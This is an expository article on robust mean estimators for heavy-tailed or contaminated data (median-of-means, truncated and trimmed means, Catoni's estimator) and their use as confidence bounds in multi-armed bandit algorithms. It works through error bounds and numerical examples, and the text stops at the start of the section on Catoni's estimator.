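# Robust mean and median estimators for heavy-tailed or contaminated data, and their use as confidence bounds in sequential decisions

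## Heavy tails, contaminated data and choosing from noisy rewards

Robust estimators estimate the centre of a distribution, usually its mean or median, and stay accurate when the data contain a few extreme values. The ordinary average does not, because one observation in a hundred, if it is large enough, can shift it by any amount. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, trace concern about the average to the early days of statistics and attribute the recent return of interest to machine learning, whose applications need estimates that are accurate with very high confidence. The need is greatest when a program acts on its own estimates, for example when it uses the results so far, with their margins of error, to choose which advertisement to show the next visitor.

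### Mean, median and moments

The mean μ of a random quantity X is its probability-weighted average, written E[X]. The median is a value with at least half of the probability at or below it and at least half at or above it. They are equal for a symmetric distribution but can differ greatly for a lopsided one. For example, a few very high earners raise the mean income but barely change the median.

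The variance σ² = E[(X − μ)²] measures spread, and its square root σ is the standard deviation. Squaring gives distant values so much weight that the variance can be infinite even when the mean exists. The central moment of order 1 + r, E|X − μ|^(1+r) with 0 < r ≤ 1, equals the variance at r = 1 and gives distant values less weight as r decreases. For example, suppose a quantity is always at least 1 and exceeds any x > 1 with probability x^(−1.5). Its mean is 3, its median is about 1.6 and its variance is infinite, but its moment of order 1 + r is finite for every r below 0.5. An r for which this moment is finite is called a tail exponent, and any upper bound v on the moment is called a moment bound.

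In the literature on sequential decisions, a distribution is called heavy-tailed when the analyst assumes only that some low-order moment is finite. *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (2026) writes the order of this moment as α instead of 1 + r, with the usual range from just above 1 up to 2. Other papers write ε for r, which can be confusing because ε is also the standard letter for the share of false values in a data set. Some probability textbooks define "heavy-tailed" more strictly and exclude all bounded quantities, but the looser usage can include them because it describes how little the analyst knows.

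### Extreme values that count and extreme values that do not

Suppose an option pays 1,000 with probability 1/1,000 and otherwise pays nothing. Its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is about 32. A run of 100 tries contains no payout with probability 0.999^100, or about 90%, and the average is then 0. Each payout adds 10 to the average, so no run of 100 tries can produce an average near the true value of 1. It takes about 3,000 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one payout. The payouts are real data and account for the whole mean, so deleting them as outliers gives the wrong answer.

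This pattern is common in online advertising, where most impressions earn nothing and a rare purchase earns a lot. *Best arm identification in rare events* (2023) models ad placement with tiny reward probabilities, large rewards and means of ordinary size.

Suppose a sensor returns 99 correct readings of 1 and, because of a transmission fault, one false reading of 10,000. The average is about 101. If the false reading were 1,000,000, the average would be about 10,000. More data do not help if the fault recurs at the same rate, because one false reading of 10,000 in every hundred keeps the average near 101. False readings like these are called contamination, and the contamination fraction ε here is 1/100. The median is 1, which is correct.

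The rare-payout option, by contrast, has a median of 0 and a mean of 1, so the same remedy fixes one problem and causes an error in the other. The analyst often cannot tell from the data alone which problem is present. For example, 99 zeros and a single 1,000 could be an accurate record of a rare payout or readings from a quiet sensor with one fault. The analyst has to use outside knowledge, either a moment bound (how far real values are likely to stray) or a limit on the share of records that may be false.

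Catoni (2010), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, makes the same distinction between his own problem of estimating the mean and classical robust statistics. The classical theory assumes that the data come from a distribution near a known model, and it can replace the mean with another measure of location, which generally differs from the mean when the distribution may have any shape. One of his simulations uses an asymmetric mixture of three Gaussian distributions with mean 1 and median about 1.6. With 1,000 observations, the sample median had visibly settled away from the mean.

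### What the average can guarantee

A confidence interval is a range, computed from the data, that contains the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the failure probability. A 95% interval has δ = 0.05. The probability is over random draws of the data, so if one repeated the experiment many times, at most about a fraction δ of the intervals would miss the true value.

For the average of n independent observations with finite variance, the standard interval comes from Chebyshev's inequality. The average has variance σ²/n, so the probability that it misses μ by t or more is at most σ²/(nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives an error of at most σ/√(nδ) with probability at least 1 − δ. For Gaussian data, the corresponding bound is σ√(2 log(2/δ)/n). Both bounds shrink like 1/√n, but Chebyshev's grows much faster as δ decreases. The table gives the number of observations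 each bound requires for an error of at most 0.1σ.

| Failure probability δ | Average, only finite variance assumed | Average, Gaussian data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,000 | 738 |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 1,521 |
| 0.000001 | 100,000,000 | 2,902 |

Chebyshev's inequality is close to tight for some distributions, so the middle column does not merely reflect a crude inequality. *Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) shows this using a distribution with only two possible values. For the finite-variance case with 1,000 observations, let a quantity equal 2,000 with probability one in four million and 0 otherwise, so that its variance is almost exactly 1 and its mean is 0.0005. A sample of 1,000 contains the large value with probability about 1/4,000, and the average is then 2, an error of nearly 2. Chebyshev's inequality caps the probability of an error of 1 or more at 1/1,000,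 which is about four times the true probability. For Gaussian data with the same variance, the true probability would be below 10^(−200).

Catoni closes most of the remaining gap to Chebyshev's bound with a symmetric distribution on three points: a large positive value, its negative and 0. For δ = 0.01, the error of the average under this distribution is within about 1.5% of the bound. His plots show that with 500 observations, the error of the average grows sharply for some finite-variance distributions once the required confidence passes 99%.

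The average has a worse error bound when the variance is infinite. For tail exponent r and moment bound v, Bubeck and colleagues show that the average exceeds μ by at most (3v/(δn^r))^(1/(1+r)) with probability 1 − δ, and that this bound is also tight in order. For r = 0.5, the bound shrinks only as n^(−1/3) and grows as δ^(−2/3) as δ falls.

None of this contradicts the central limit theorem, which says that the average of n observations from a fixed distribution becomes approximately Gaussian as n goes to infinity. A learner has a finite n and does not know the distribution, and for any n there is some distribution whose rare value has probably not yet appeared. The problem was also hard to see when statisticians judged estimators by mean squared error. The average has a mean squared error of σ²/n for every distribution with variance σ², and Catoni remarks that statisticians therefore saw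 no reason to improve on it.

Lugosi and Mendelson call an estimator sub-Gaussian if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error is at most a constant times σ√(log(2/δ)/n), as it is for the average of Gaussian data. No estimator can improve on this order for all distributions with finite variance. The average falls far short of this guarantee when δ is small, so whether to replace it depends on whether the application needs a small δ.

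### Options, regret and the best arm

The standard model of repeated choice is the multi-armed bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A learner faces K options, called arms, and each arm i has an unknown reward distribution with mean μ_i. In every round the learner picks one arm and sees a reward from that arm only. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, trace the problem to clinical trials, where a doctor must choose a treatment for the next patient using the results from previous patients, and list ad placement and packet routing among its later uses. Testing a doubtful arm uses a round that could have gone to the arm that looks best, but without such tests the learner may never find out that the doubtful arm is better.

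The gap of arm i is Δ_i = μ* − μ_i, where μ* is the largest mean. The regret over T rounds is the expected reward lost by not always playing the best arm. It equals the sum over all arms of the gap Δ_i times the expected number of plays of arm i. For example, playing an arm with gap 0.5 for 200 rounds loses 100 in expected reward, whatever the order of play. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call this quantity pseudo-regret, to distinguish it from a comparison with the arm that had the highest total reward on the actual draws. Chance alone makes that comparison fluctuate by about √T, while pseudo-regret can grow as slowly as log T.

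Choosing the arm with the higher sample average can lead to large regret. Let one arm be the rare-payout option with mean 1 and the other pay 0.5 every time. The learner tries each arm 100 times and from then on plays the one with the higher average. With probability 0.9 the rare-payout arm has paid nothing in its 100 trials, so the learner plays the other arm in every remaining round. Over a million rounds, its regret is then about 500,000.

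In best-arm identification, only the learner's final choice matters, not the rewards collected along the way. In the fixed-confidence version, the learner decides when to stop and tries to use the smallest expected number of samples while naming the best arm with error probability at most δ. In the fixed-budget version, the number of samples is given and the learner minimises the chance of error. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016) defines the fixed-confidence problem this way and covers reward families described by a single parameter. *Optimal δ-Correct Best-Arm Selection for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (Agrawal, Juneja and Glynn, 2019) extends the problem to heavy-tailed arms, with an algorithm that attains the theoretical minimum number of samples as δ tends to 0.

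### The upper confidence bound rule

The best-known approach to the bandit problem is to be optimistic. The learner computes an upper confidence bound (UCB) for each arm, which is the estimate plus the width of its confidence interval, and plays the arm with the largest bound. An arm can have a high bound because its rewards have been high or because the learner has rarely tried it, so this rule leads the learner both to play good arms and to test uncertain ones.

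Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave the version that most later work modifies. It requires rewards between 0 and 1. After one play of each arm, the learner in round t plays the arm with the largest value of

average reward + √(2 ln t / s),

where s is the number of times the learner has played that arm. For rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality (a much sharper relative of Chebyshev's for bounded quantities) puts the probability that the average errs by more than this width, in a given direction, at no more than t^(−4).

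If the learner plays a worse arm with gap Δ, then either the best arm's upper bound has fallen below its true mean, the worse arm's average exceeds its true mean by more than the width, or the worse arm has so few plays that twice its width exceeds Δ. The first two are failures of a confidence bound, and the third becomes impossible after 8 ln T/Δ² plays. There are at most t² possible pairs of play counts in round t, each with failure probability at most 2t^(−4), and these bounds sum to π²/3 over all rounds. The expected number of plays of the worse arm is therefore at most 8 ln T/Δ² plus a small constant. With Δ = 0.1 and a million rounds, that is about 11,000 plays, or 1.1% of the total. Lai and Robbins had already proved in 1985 that regret must grow at least logarithmically, so only the constant can be improved.

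Little in this argument depends on rewards being between 0 and 1. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (2025) identifies the key step: a learner using such an algorithm can play a worse arm more than a certain number of times only if a confidence bound fails. The argument therefore works with any estimator that has a suitable bound.

### Why repeated choice calls for a very small δ

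A learner who compares many estimates needs all of them to be right at once. The general-purpose method is a union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities. With K estimates and an overall failure probability of δ, it allows each estimate only δ/K. Catoni's example is choosing 10 parameters out of 100, which gives about 1.7 × 10^13 possible sets. At an overall δ of 0.05, going from one estimate to that many makes a Gaussian interval roughly three times as wide and a Chebyshev interval about four million times as wide.

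The UCB rule uses a failure probability of t^(−4) at round t, which is already 10^(−12) by round 1,000. If the rule uses the average of finite-variance rewards with Chebyshev's width, the width after s plays of an arm is σt²/√s. Bringing it below Δ/2 would take 4σ²t⁴/Δ² plays of that arm, far more than the t rounds that have passed unless the gap Δ is enormous compared with σ. Relaxing the failure probability to δ = 1/t lowers the number to 4σ²t/Δ², but this still exceeds t whenever Δ is below 2σ, so the intervals never become narrow enough for the learner to rule out a worse arm. Liu and Zhao used the average for heavy-tailed bandits in 2011, and Bubeck and colleagues point out that the resulting regret grows as a power of T.

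Knowing a hard limit on the rewards does not help much either. If the learner knows only that all rewards lie between 0 and 1,000, the width in the original rule grows a thousandfold and the bound on plays of the worse arm a millionfold. For the rare-payout arm against the sure 0.5, that bound is about 440 million plays, though the run has only one million rounds.

The rule needs an estimator whose interval widens with log(1/δ) when the analyst assumes only a finite variance, or even just a finite moment of order 1 + r. *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2026) uses the median-of-means instead of the average for heavy-tailed rewards. This estimator averages the data in separate blocks and returns the median of the block averages.

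## Median-of-means: procedure, error bound and number of blocks

The median-of-means estimator splits n observations into k blocks of m = n/k observations, averages each block, and takes the median of the k averages. Suppose the blocks are (1.2, 0.8, 1.0), (0.9, 40, 1.1) and (1.3, 0.7, 1.3). Their averages are 1.0, 14.0 and 1.1, so the estimate is 1.1, whereas the average of all nine values is about 5.4. The value 40 distorts the average of its own block, but the estimate would still be 1.1 if that value were 4,000.

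The assignment of observations to blocks must not depend on their values. Independent observations can be assigned in order of arrival or after a random shuffle. Sorting the data first would put all the extreme values in the outer blocks and make the result close to the sample median. If k does not divide n, some blocks can hold one more observation than others. The estimator is the ordinary average when k = 1 and the sample median when k = n. Høgsgaard and Paudice (2025), in *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means*, attribute the method's popularity to its simplicity, since its running time is nearly proportional to n and its only setting is the number of blocks.

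Median-of-means was used in several fields before statisticians applied it to heavy-tailed data. Nemirovsky and Yudin used it in 1983 for optimisation with noisy measurements, Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani in 1986 for sampling from large discrete structures, and Alon, Matias and Szegedy in 1996 for summarising data streams too long to store. *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* (Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues, 2015) describes the construction as implicit in this older work, which predates the name. *Solving Stochastic Fixed-Point Equations with High Probability* (2026) uses it as a form of boosting, which turns an estimate that is right with some constant probability into one that is right with probability 1 − δ, while the number of samples grows only with log(1/δ).

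### The error bound

The proof, which Lugosi and Mendelson give in full, needs only a finite variance σ². Each block average has mean μ and variance σ²/m, so by Chebyshev's inequality it differs from μ by more than 2σ/√m with probability at most 1/4. We call a block bad if this happens.

If fewer than half of the blocks are bad, then more than half of the block averages lie within 2σ/√m of μ, and so does their median. The median can therefore differ from μ by more than 2σ/√m only if at least k/2 blocks are bad, and the expected number of bad blocks is at most k/4.

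The blocks share no observations, so their means are independent, and each misses the true mean by more than 2σ/√m with probability at most 1/4. The median misses by that much only if at least half of the block means do, so the share that miss must exceed its expected value by at least 1/4. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share exceeds its expected value by s or more with probability at most e^(−2ks²). Setting s = 1/4 shows that the median misses by more than 2σ/√m with probability at most e^(−k/8).

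To reach a failure probability δ, the analyst sets k = ⌈8 log(1/δ)⌉, where log is the natural logarithm and the brackets mean rounding up. Since m = n/k, the error 2σ/√m is then, apart from rounding, at most

σ√(32 log(1/δ)/n).

The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality only at level 1/4, where it loses little precision, and reaches a small δ by using more blocks. Dividing δ by ten takes about 18 more blocks of the same size, whereas Chebyshev's bound for the overall average would need ten times as many observations.

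The table gives the error bounds for n = 1,000 observations with σ = 1. The last column is the corresponding bound for the average of Gaussian data.

| Failure probability δ | Average, only finite variance assumed | Blocks k | Median-of-means, only finite variance assumed | Average, Gaussian data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 37 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 56 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| 0.000001 | 31.6 | 111 | 0.66 | 0.17 |

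Median-of-means has a narrower error bound than the average only when δ is below about 0.006. This threshold solves 1/δ = 32 log(1/δ), so it does not depend on n or σ. With 1,000 observations and 95% confidence, the median-of-means bound is more than twice as wide as Chebyshev's bound for the average (0.31 against 0.14), so an analyst who needs only a single estimate at that level has no reason to switch. At the failure probability of 10^(−12) that the UCB rule uses at round 1,000, the bounds for the same sample size are 0.94 for median-of-means and about 31,600 for the average.

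The analyst needs only δ to choose k, and so can compute the estimate without knowing σ. The width of the interval around the estimate is a multiple of σ, so computing the interval does require σ.

### How many blocks

The figure of 8 log(1/δ) blocks comes from the proof's choice to define a bad block so that its probability is at most 1/4. If a different error threshold makes that probability at most q, the same argument needs log(1/δ)/(2(1/2 − q)²) blocks. The constant in the error bound is smallest at q = 1/6, where it is 27 instead of 32, with 4.5 log(1/δ) blocks. *Certifying localizable quantum properties with constant sample complexity* (2025), a paper on checking quantum states by measurement, uses this version.

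Devroye and colleagues use only ⌈log(1/δ)⌉ blocks. They allow each block a larger error, 2e times its standard deviation σ/√m (with e ≈ 2.718), so that a block is bad with probability at most about 3.4%. They then bound the probability that half the blocks are bad by counting the ways this could happen, instead of using Hoeffding's inequality. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.001, this gives 7 blocks of 142 observations and an error bound of 0.46σ, compared with 56 blocks and 0.47σ from the Hoeffding argument. Since the two bounds are almost equal, the choice between 7 and 56 blocks depends on the shape of the data. Larger blocks reduce the bias that skewness causes.

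Choosing a number of blocks far outside this range loosens the error bound. With one block, the estimator is the average and its error bound is Chebyshev's. With many more than 8 log(1/δ) blocks, each block is smaller than necessary, and the bound 2σ√(k/n) grows with the square root of the number of blocks k.

Estimating several means at once takes only a few more blocks per mean. By the union bound, estimating N means with a joint failure probability δ takes 8 log(N/δ) blocks for each, which is 37 more for 100 means than for one. Høgsgaard and Paudice extend this to infinitely many means, one for each function in a class, by approximating the class with a finite set. The number of blocks then grows with the logarithm of that set's size.

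For each number of blocks k, the proof bounds the error at one failure probability δ. Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, contrast this with a bound that covers errors of every size. An analyst who wants the best guarantee at two values of δ has to compute two estimates with different block counts. Lugosi and Mendelson show that this is unavoidable if the analyst assumes only a finite variance.

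### When the variance is infinite

The argument survives almost unchanged if only the central moment of order 1 + r is finite, with 0 < r < 1 and moment bound v. Chebyshev's inequality no longer applies, but averaging still helps. An inequality that von Bahr and Esseen published in 1965 bounds the moment of order 1 + r of a block average, taken around μ, by 2v/m^r. *Bilateral Trade Under Heavy-Tailed Valuations* (2026), a paper on setting prices between a buyer and a seller, uses it for a short proof. By Markov's inequality, a block average misses μ by more than

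(8v)^(1/(1+r)) / m^(r/(1+r))

with probability at most 1/4. The rest of the proof is the same as before, since it used nothing about the blocks except this 1/4. With k = 8 log(1/δ), the two factors of 8 combine and the error is at most

8 v^(1/(1+r)) (log(1/δ)/n)^(r/(1+r)).

At r = 1, this bound has the finite-variance rate with a slightly worse constant. At r = 0.5, the error shrinks as n^(−1/3), as it does for the average, so halving it takes eight times as many observations. The two bounds again differ in how they depend on δ. With r = 0.5, v = 1, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.001, the median-of-means bound is about 1.5, and the bound Bubeck and colleagues derived for the average is about 21.

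The procedure uses only k, not r or v. Van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis*, consider this an advantage that makes up for its worse constants, since the estimators with the best constants need both r and v.

Robust estimators are partly unnecessary when rewards cannot be negative. Rare large values can then occur only on the positive side, so the average may land far above the mean but seldom lands far below it. Eshima and colleagues credit Aminian (2026) with an exponential bound on the lower tail that holds even for infinite variance. If the second moment is finite, the probability that the average falls below μ by t or more is at most exp(−nt²/(2E[X²])). Eshima and colleagues extend the result to other functions of the data, including median-of-means. A bandit learner still needs bounds in both directions for the UCB rule.

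### What no estimator can beat

Devroye and colleagues show that the rate (log(1/δ)/n)^(r/(1+r)) is the best possible, up to a constant. Their argument uses two distributions that often produce identical data. Under the first, an observation equals c with probability p and 0 otherwise. The second has −c in place of c. Their means are pc and −pc, and their spread is the same.

The argument, slightly simplified, is as follows. Under either distribution, all n observations are 0 with probability (1 − p)^n. An estimator returns the same number for n zeros whichever distribution they came from. The two means are 2pc apart, so this number differs from at least one of them by at least pc. If (1 − p)^n = δ, the estimator therefore has an error of at least pc with probability at least δ for one of the two distributions.

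What remains is to express pc through the variance. Both distributions have σ² = c²p(1 − p), so pc = σ√(p/(1 − p)). Inserting the chosen p gives

σ√(δ^(−1/n) − 1), which is at least σ√(log(1/δ)/n).

For r < 1, the same calculation gives an error of at least half of v^(1/(1+r)) (log(1/δ)/n)^(r/(1+r)). So when the variance is infinite, no method can give intervals that shrink like 1/√n for all distributions with the same moment bound. Degenne and Mathieu (2024), in *Information Lower Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation*, found a small mistake in the constants of the published proof, which does not affect the rate.

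In the example with n = 1,000, σ = 1 and δ = 0.001, the lower bound is 0.083 and the median-of-means bound is 0.47, a ratio of √32. The lower bound can be raised. Distributions with variance σ² include the Gaussian ones, and Catoni proved that no estimator beats the average on Gaussian data, so the constant under the square root must be at least 2 for small δ. Van Parys and Zwart recover Catoni's result that an estimator can attain this 2, and they also establish the exact constant for infinite variance. The standard median-of-means guarantee, whose constant is 32, therefore requires 16 times as many observations as the best possible guarantee for the same error.

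The unsimplified bound σ√(δ^(−1/n) − 1) matters when n is small and δ is tiny. For n = 10 and δ = 10^(−12) it equals 3.85σ, so after ten plays of an arm no method can give a narrower interval at that confidence. Once log(1/δ) is larger than n, the bound grows exponentially in log(1/δ)/n. Degenne and Mathieu construct an estimator whose error grows in this way when δ is much smaller than 1/n, but it is hard to compute. Median-of-means with 8 log(1/δ) blocks needs at least one observation in each block, which requires 222 observations at δ = 10^(−12).

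### Bias on skewed data

The median of the block averages estimates the median of their distribution, which equals μ only if that distribution is balanced around its mean, and for skewed data it is not. An extreme case is the rare-payout option, which pays 1,000 with probability 1/1,000 and otherwise nothing. With 1,000 observations in 37 blocks, each block of 27 has about a 2.7% chance of containing a payout. Nearly all block averages are 0, so the estimate is 0 too, although the mean is 1.

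A block needs at least 693 observations to have a better than even chance of containing a payout. Splitting 38,000 observations into 56 blocks gives each about 679, so the median-of-means estimate is 0 more often than not, while the ordinary average typically errs by about 0.16. The median-of-means guarantee holds throughout, because σ is about 32 and the interval is wide enough to contain the true mean of 1. For this option, however, the ordinary average is a better estimate than the centre of the interval.

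The median of any distribution lies within one standard deviation of its mean. The median of a block average is therefore within σ/√m of μ, and the bias shrinks as blocks grow. It shrinks much faster when the skewness is milder. For example, exponentially distributed observations with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, a common model for waiting times, have a median of 0.69. The median of a block average is about 1 − 1/(3m), which is 0.963 for blocks of 9, 0.988 for blocks of 27 and 0.998 for blocks of 142.

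With n = 1,000, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.04. The bias is about a third of the standard deviation for blocks of 27 and almost as large as the standard deviation for blocks of 9. If the block size stays at 27 as n increases, the standard deviation goes to 0 but the estimate converges to 0.988.

Minsker and Strawn (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Estimation and Rates of Convergence in Normal Approximation*, turned this observation into a better bound. They assume a finite third absolute central moment, ρ = E|X − μ|³. The Berry–Esseen theorem then limits how far the distribution of a block average can be from a Gaussian one, and with it how far its median can be from μ. In the version that Lugosi and Mendelson give, the error is at most

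3.15 × (σ√(log(2/δ)/(2n)) + ρk/(2σ²n))

with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that √(log(2/δ)/(2k)) + ρ/(2σ³√m) is at most 1/4. The first term is the random fluctuation, with no k in it. The second is the bias, which grows in proportion to k and stays below the first term as long as k is at most (2σ³/ρ)√n.

This bound permits up to a constant times √n blocks, far more than 8 log(1/δ), and the choice of k no longer depends on δ. For the exponential distribution, ρ is about 2.4. With a million observations, 800 blocks satisfy the condition for every δ down to about 10^(−32). At δ = 0.001 the error bound is 0.009, compared with 0.015 from the standard proof and 0.032 from Chebyshev's inequality for the average. But the condition excludes small samples. With 1,000 exponential observations and 26 blocks, close to the largest number that keeps the bias term below the noise term, no useful δ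 satisfies it.

Under the same assumption, if k grows with n but more slowly than √n, the distribution of √n times the error approaches a Gaussian with variance πσ²/2. This is because the block averages are nearly Gaussian with variance σ²/m, and the median of k Gaussian values has about π/2 times the variance of their average. The average of all the data has variance σ² on the same scale, so median-of-means needs about 57% more observations for the same typical error.

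*U-statistics of growing order and sub-Gaussian mean estimators with sharp constants* (Minsker, 2022) shows that the same pattern holds for small failure probabilities. For suitable k, the error is at most about σ√(π log(2/δ)/n). The constant π is far below 32 and not much above the ideal 2. Much of the apparent inefficiency of median-of-means thus comes from the standard proof, which applies Chebyshev's inequality to block averages that are usually close to Gaussian.

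The smaller constant, π, is an approximation for large k and large blocks, and how large they must be depends on the unknown distribution. If the moment of order 2 + a is finite for some 0 < a ≤ 1, the approximation holds if k grows more slowly than n^(a/(1+a)), which is √n for a = 1. If only the variance is finite, the approximation can need arbitrarily many samples to become accurate. A learner who knows only σ can therefore rely on the constants 32 or 27, but not on π.

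### Overlapping blocks

The remaining 57% comes from the arbitrary split into blocks. Two analysts who shuffle the same data differently get different estimates, and the difference contains no information about μ. Minsker's estimator instead averages every subset of m observations and takes the median of these averages, so the order of the data no longer matters. For m = 2 this is the Hodges–Lehmann estimator from 1963.

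The variance on the √n scale falls from πσ²/2 to σ², the same as for the average. This holds for every distribution with finite variance as long as m grows fast enough to make the bias negligible. To reduce the constant for small δ from π to 2, Minsker assumes more than about 2.62 finite moments and a smoothness condition on the distribution.

Using all subsets is impractical, since 1,000 observations have more than 10^52 subsets of size 27. Minsker (2023), in *Efficient median of means estimator*, reduces the number by combining small blocks. The analyst cuts each of the k ordinary blocks into l smaller ones, averages each small block, and then averages the l means in every combination of l small blocks out of the lk available. Each combination still covers m observations. With 1,000 observations, 37 blocks and l = 3, there are 111 small blocks of 9 and 221,815 combinations, few enough to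 compute easily.

This version also has weaker requirements. It reaches the constant 2 if some moment of order above 2 is finite and l grows slowly with the block size, for example as its logarithm. It needs no smoothness condition.

The explicit bounds for ordinary median-of-means also hold for the overlapping version. The share of bad averages among all combinations of small blocks equals the share in one ordinary split, averaged over all ways of shuffling the small blocks. Hoeffding's method works for this average as well as for a single split, so the failure probability is again at most e^(−k/8). A learner who needs a width that is valid for every distribution with variance σ² can therefore keep the constant 32 and still expect a more accurate estimate.

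The number of combinations grows quickly with l, so for larger l Minsker suggests drawing some of them at random. If the number drawn is much larger than k, the estimate has the same Gaussian limit with variance σ². He left open whether the sharp bounds for small δ still hold with random selection.

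## Truncated means, trimmed means and Catoni's estimator

The standard error bound for median-of-means, σ√(32 log(1/δ)/n), is four times as wide as the best possible bound. The main alternatives limit the effect of individual extreme values without splitting the data into blocks. A truncated mean drops values beyond a preset threshold, and a trimmed mean drops a set number of the largest and smallest values. Catoni's estimator keeps every value, but the influence of a large deviation grows only logarithmically with its size.

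### Truncated means

The truncated mean needs a tail exponent r and a bound u on the raw moment, so that E|X|^(1+r) ≤ u. The raw moment measures distance from zero, whereas the moment bound v concerns distance from the mean. In the version that Bubeck and colleagues analyse, the t-th observation counts only if its absolute value is at most

B_t = (ut/log(1/δ))^(1/(1+r)).

The estimator replaces every value larger than its threshold with 0 and divides the sum by n. For u = 1, r = 1 and δ = 10^(−6), the threshold is 0.27 for the first observation, 2.7 for the hundredth and 8.5 for the thousandth. Because the threshold depends on an observation's position, a learner with a fixed δ can decide whether to keep each observation as it arrives.

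Dropping values causes a bias, and the values that remain still fluctuate. A value beyond B satisfies |X| ≤ |X|^(1+r)/B^r, so a threshold B shifts the mean by at most u/B^r. For r = 1, the average of this bias over all n thresholds is at most 2√(u log(1/δ)/n). The remaining values are bounded, so Bernstein's inequality applies, which uses both the range and the variance of a bounded quantity. It limits the fluctuation to √2 + 1/3 times √(u log(1/δ)/n). A higher threshold would reduce the bias and increase the fluctuation, and this choice keeps both at the same order. The constants add up to about 3.75, which Bubeck and colleagues round up to give an error of at most

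4 u^(1/(1+r)) (log(1/δ)/n)^(r/(1+r))

in each direction, with probability at least 1 − δ. An analyst who knows n in advance can use the final threshold for every observation, which halves the bias term and lowers 3.75 to 2.75.

One serious flaw of the method is that adding a constant to all the data does not simply shift the estimate by that constant. Suppose the rewards have mean 0 and variance 1, so u = 1 is valid. With n = 1,000 and δ = 10^(−6), the error bound is 0.47. If every reward rises by 10, u must rise to 101 and the bound becomes 4.7, although the problem is no harder. If the analyst leaves u at 1, the estimator drops nearly all the data and returns a value near 0 instead of 10. In a bandit problem, this shift can change which arms the learner plays.

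Measuring distances from a preliminary estimate instead of from zero removes the flaw. *Improved Concentration for Mean Estimators via Shrinkage* (Catão, Resende and Orenstein, 2025) studies estimators that start from a preliminary estimate κ and add the average of (X_i − κ)w_i, where the weight w_i falls from 1 towards 0 as X_i lies further from κ. If κ comes from separate data and the variance is finite, the estimator's error is at most a constant times (σ + R)√(log(1/δ)/n), where R is the error of κ at failure probability δ. If κ is off by 3σ, the bound is therefore only four times as large as it would be with an exact κ. The result requires a sufficiently large n and a distribution without point masses.

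### Trimmed means

The trimmed mean sorts the data, removes the k smallest and k largest values, and averages the remaining n − 2k. It equals the sample mean at k = 0 and a sample median at the largest possible k. Because the trimming depends only on the order of the observations, shifting the data shifts the estimate by the same amount.

Trimming a fixed share of the data, such as 10% at each end, leaves a bias on skewed data that does not shrink as the sample grows. For exponentially distributed observations with mean 1, the 10% trimmed mean converges to 0.83. Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, instead remove k values from each end, where k is log(4/δ) rounded up and does not grow with n. At δ = 10^(−6), k is 16. With 1,000 exponential observations, the trimmed mean is then centred near 0.95, and its bias of 0.05 exceeds the sample mean's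 standard error of 0.03. With a million observations, the bias is 0.00016, well below the standard error of 0.001.

The proof treats the smallest and largest remaining values' neighbours, the cut-off points, as fixed. The observations between them then behave like independent draws from a bounded distribution, so Bernstein's inequality applies again. What remains is to show that the mean of this bounded distribution is close to μ. If only the variance is finite, the error exceeds

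(12.2 + 9.7x)σ/√n

with probability at most 4e^(−x²/2), where k is x²/2 rounded up. For n = 1,000, σ = 1 and δ = 10^(−6), the bound is 2.07, three times the median-of-means bound. Lugosi and Mendelson analyse a version that uses half of the data to find the cut-off points and then clips the other half to them instead of dropping values. Its bound in the same example is 1.6.

The large constants come from the proofs, and Oliveira and colleagues show that they disappear in large samples. For any fixed distribution with finite variance, the error bound approaches the Gaussian one as n grows. If a moment of order above 2 is finite, the required sample size can be calculated. For Gaussian data and δ = 10^(−6), the condition based on the fourth moment requires more than about 40 billion observations. Oliveira and colleagues regard these constants as too large to be practically meaningful.

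Oliveira and colleagues' Gaussian approximation is more informative about small failure probabilities than the Berry–Esseen theorem. That theorem bounds the difference between the true and Gaussian probabilities by a multiple of 1/√n, which is uninformative about an event of probability 10^(−6) unless n is very large. They instead bound the ratio of the two probabilities. If a moment of order above 2 is finite, this ratio tends to 1 for the event that the trimmed mean errs by more than xσ/√n, even when x grows slowly with n.

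The same holds with σ replaced by the standard deviation of the trimmed sample, so the analyst can compute an interval of nearly Gaussian width without knowing σ. An interval that uses the standard deviation of all the data also has approximately the right coverage, but a single extreme value can make it very wide.

This approximation also needs very large samples. If the fourth moment is finite, k must exceed log(1/δ) and still be small compared with n^(1/10). For δ = 10^(−6), k must be at least 14, and n^(1/10) reaches 14 only at about 290 billion observations, so a learner with a few thousand observations cannot rely on the approximation for a guarantee.

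When the variance is infinite, the trimmed mean still attains the best possible rate up to a constant, and k does not depend on r or v. Practitioners used the trimmed mean decades before these proofs. Oliveira and colleagues cite a 1977 comparison by Stigler on real data sets, in which the 10% trimmed mean was often among the best estimators. They also cite a 1982 reanalysis, in which its results were less favourable but still good.

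### Catoni's estimator

The average of the data is the number y that solves Σ(X_i − y) = 0. Catoni replaces each deviation with a function that grows more slowly, so his estimate is the y that solves

Σ ψ(α(X_i − y)) = 0.

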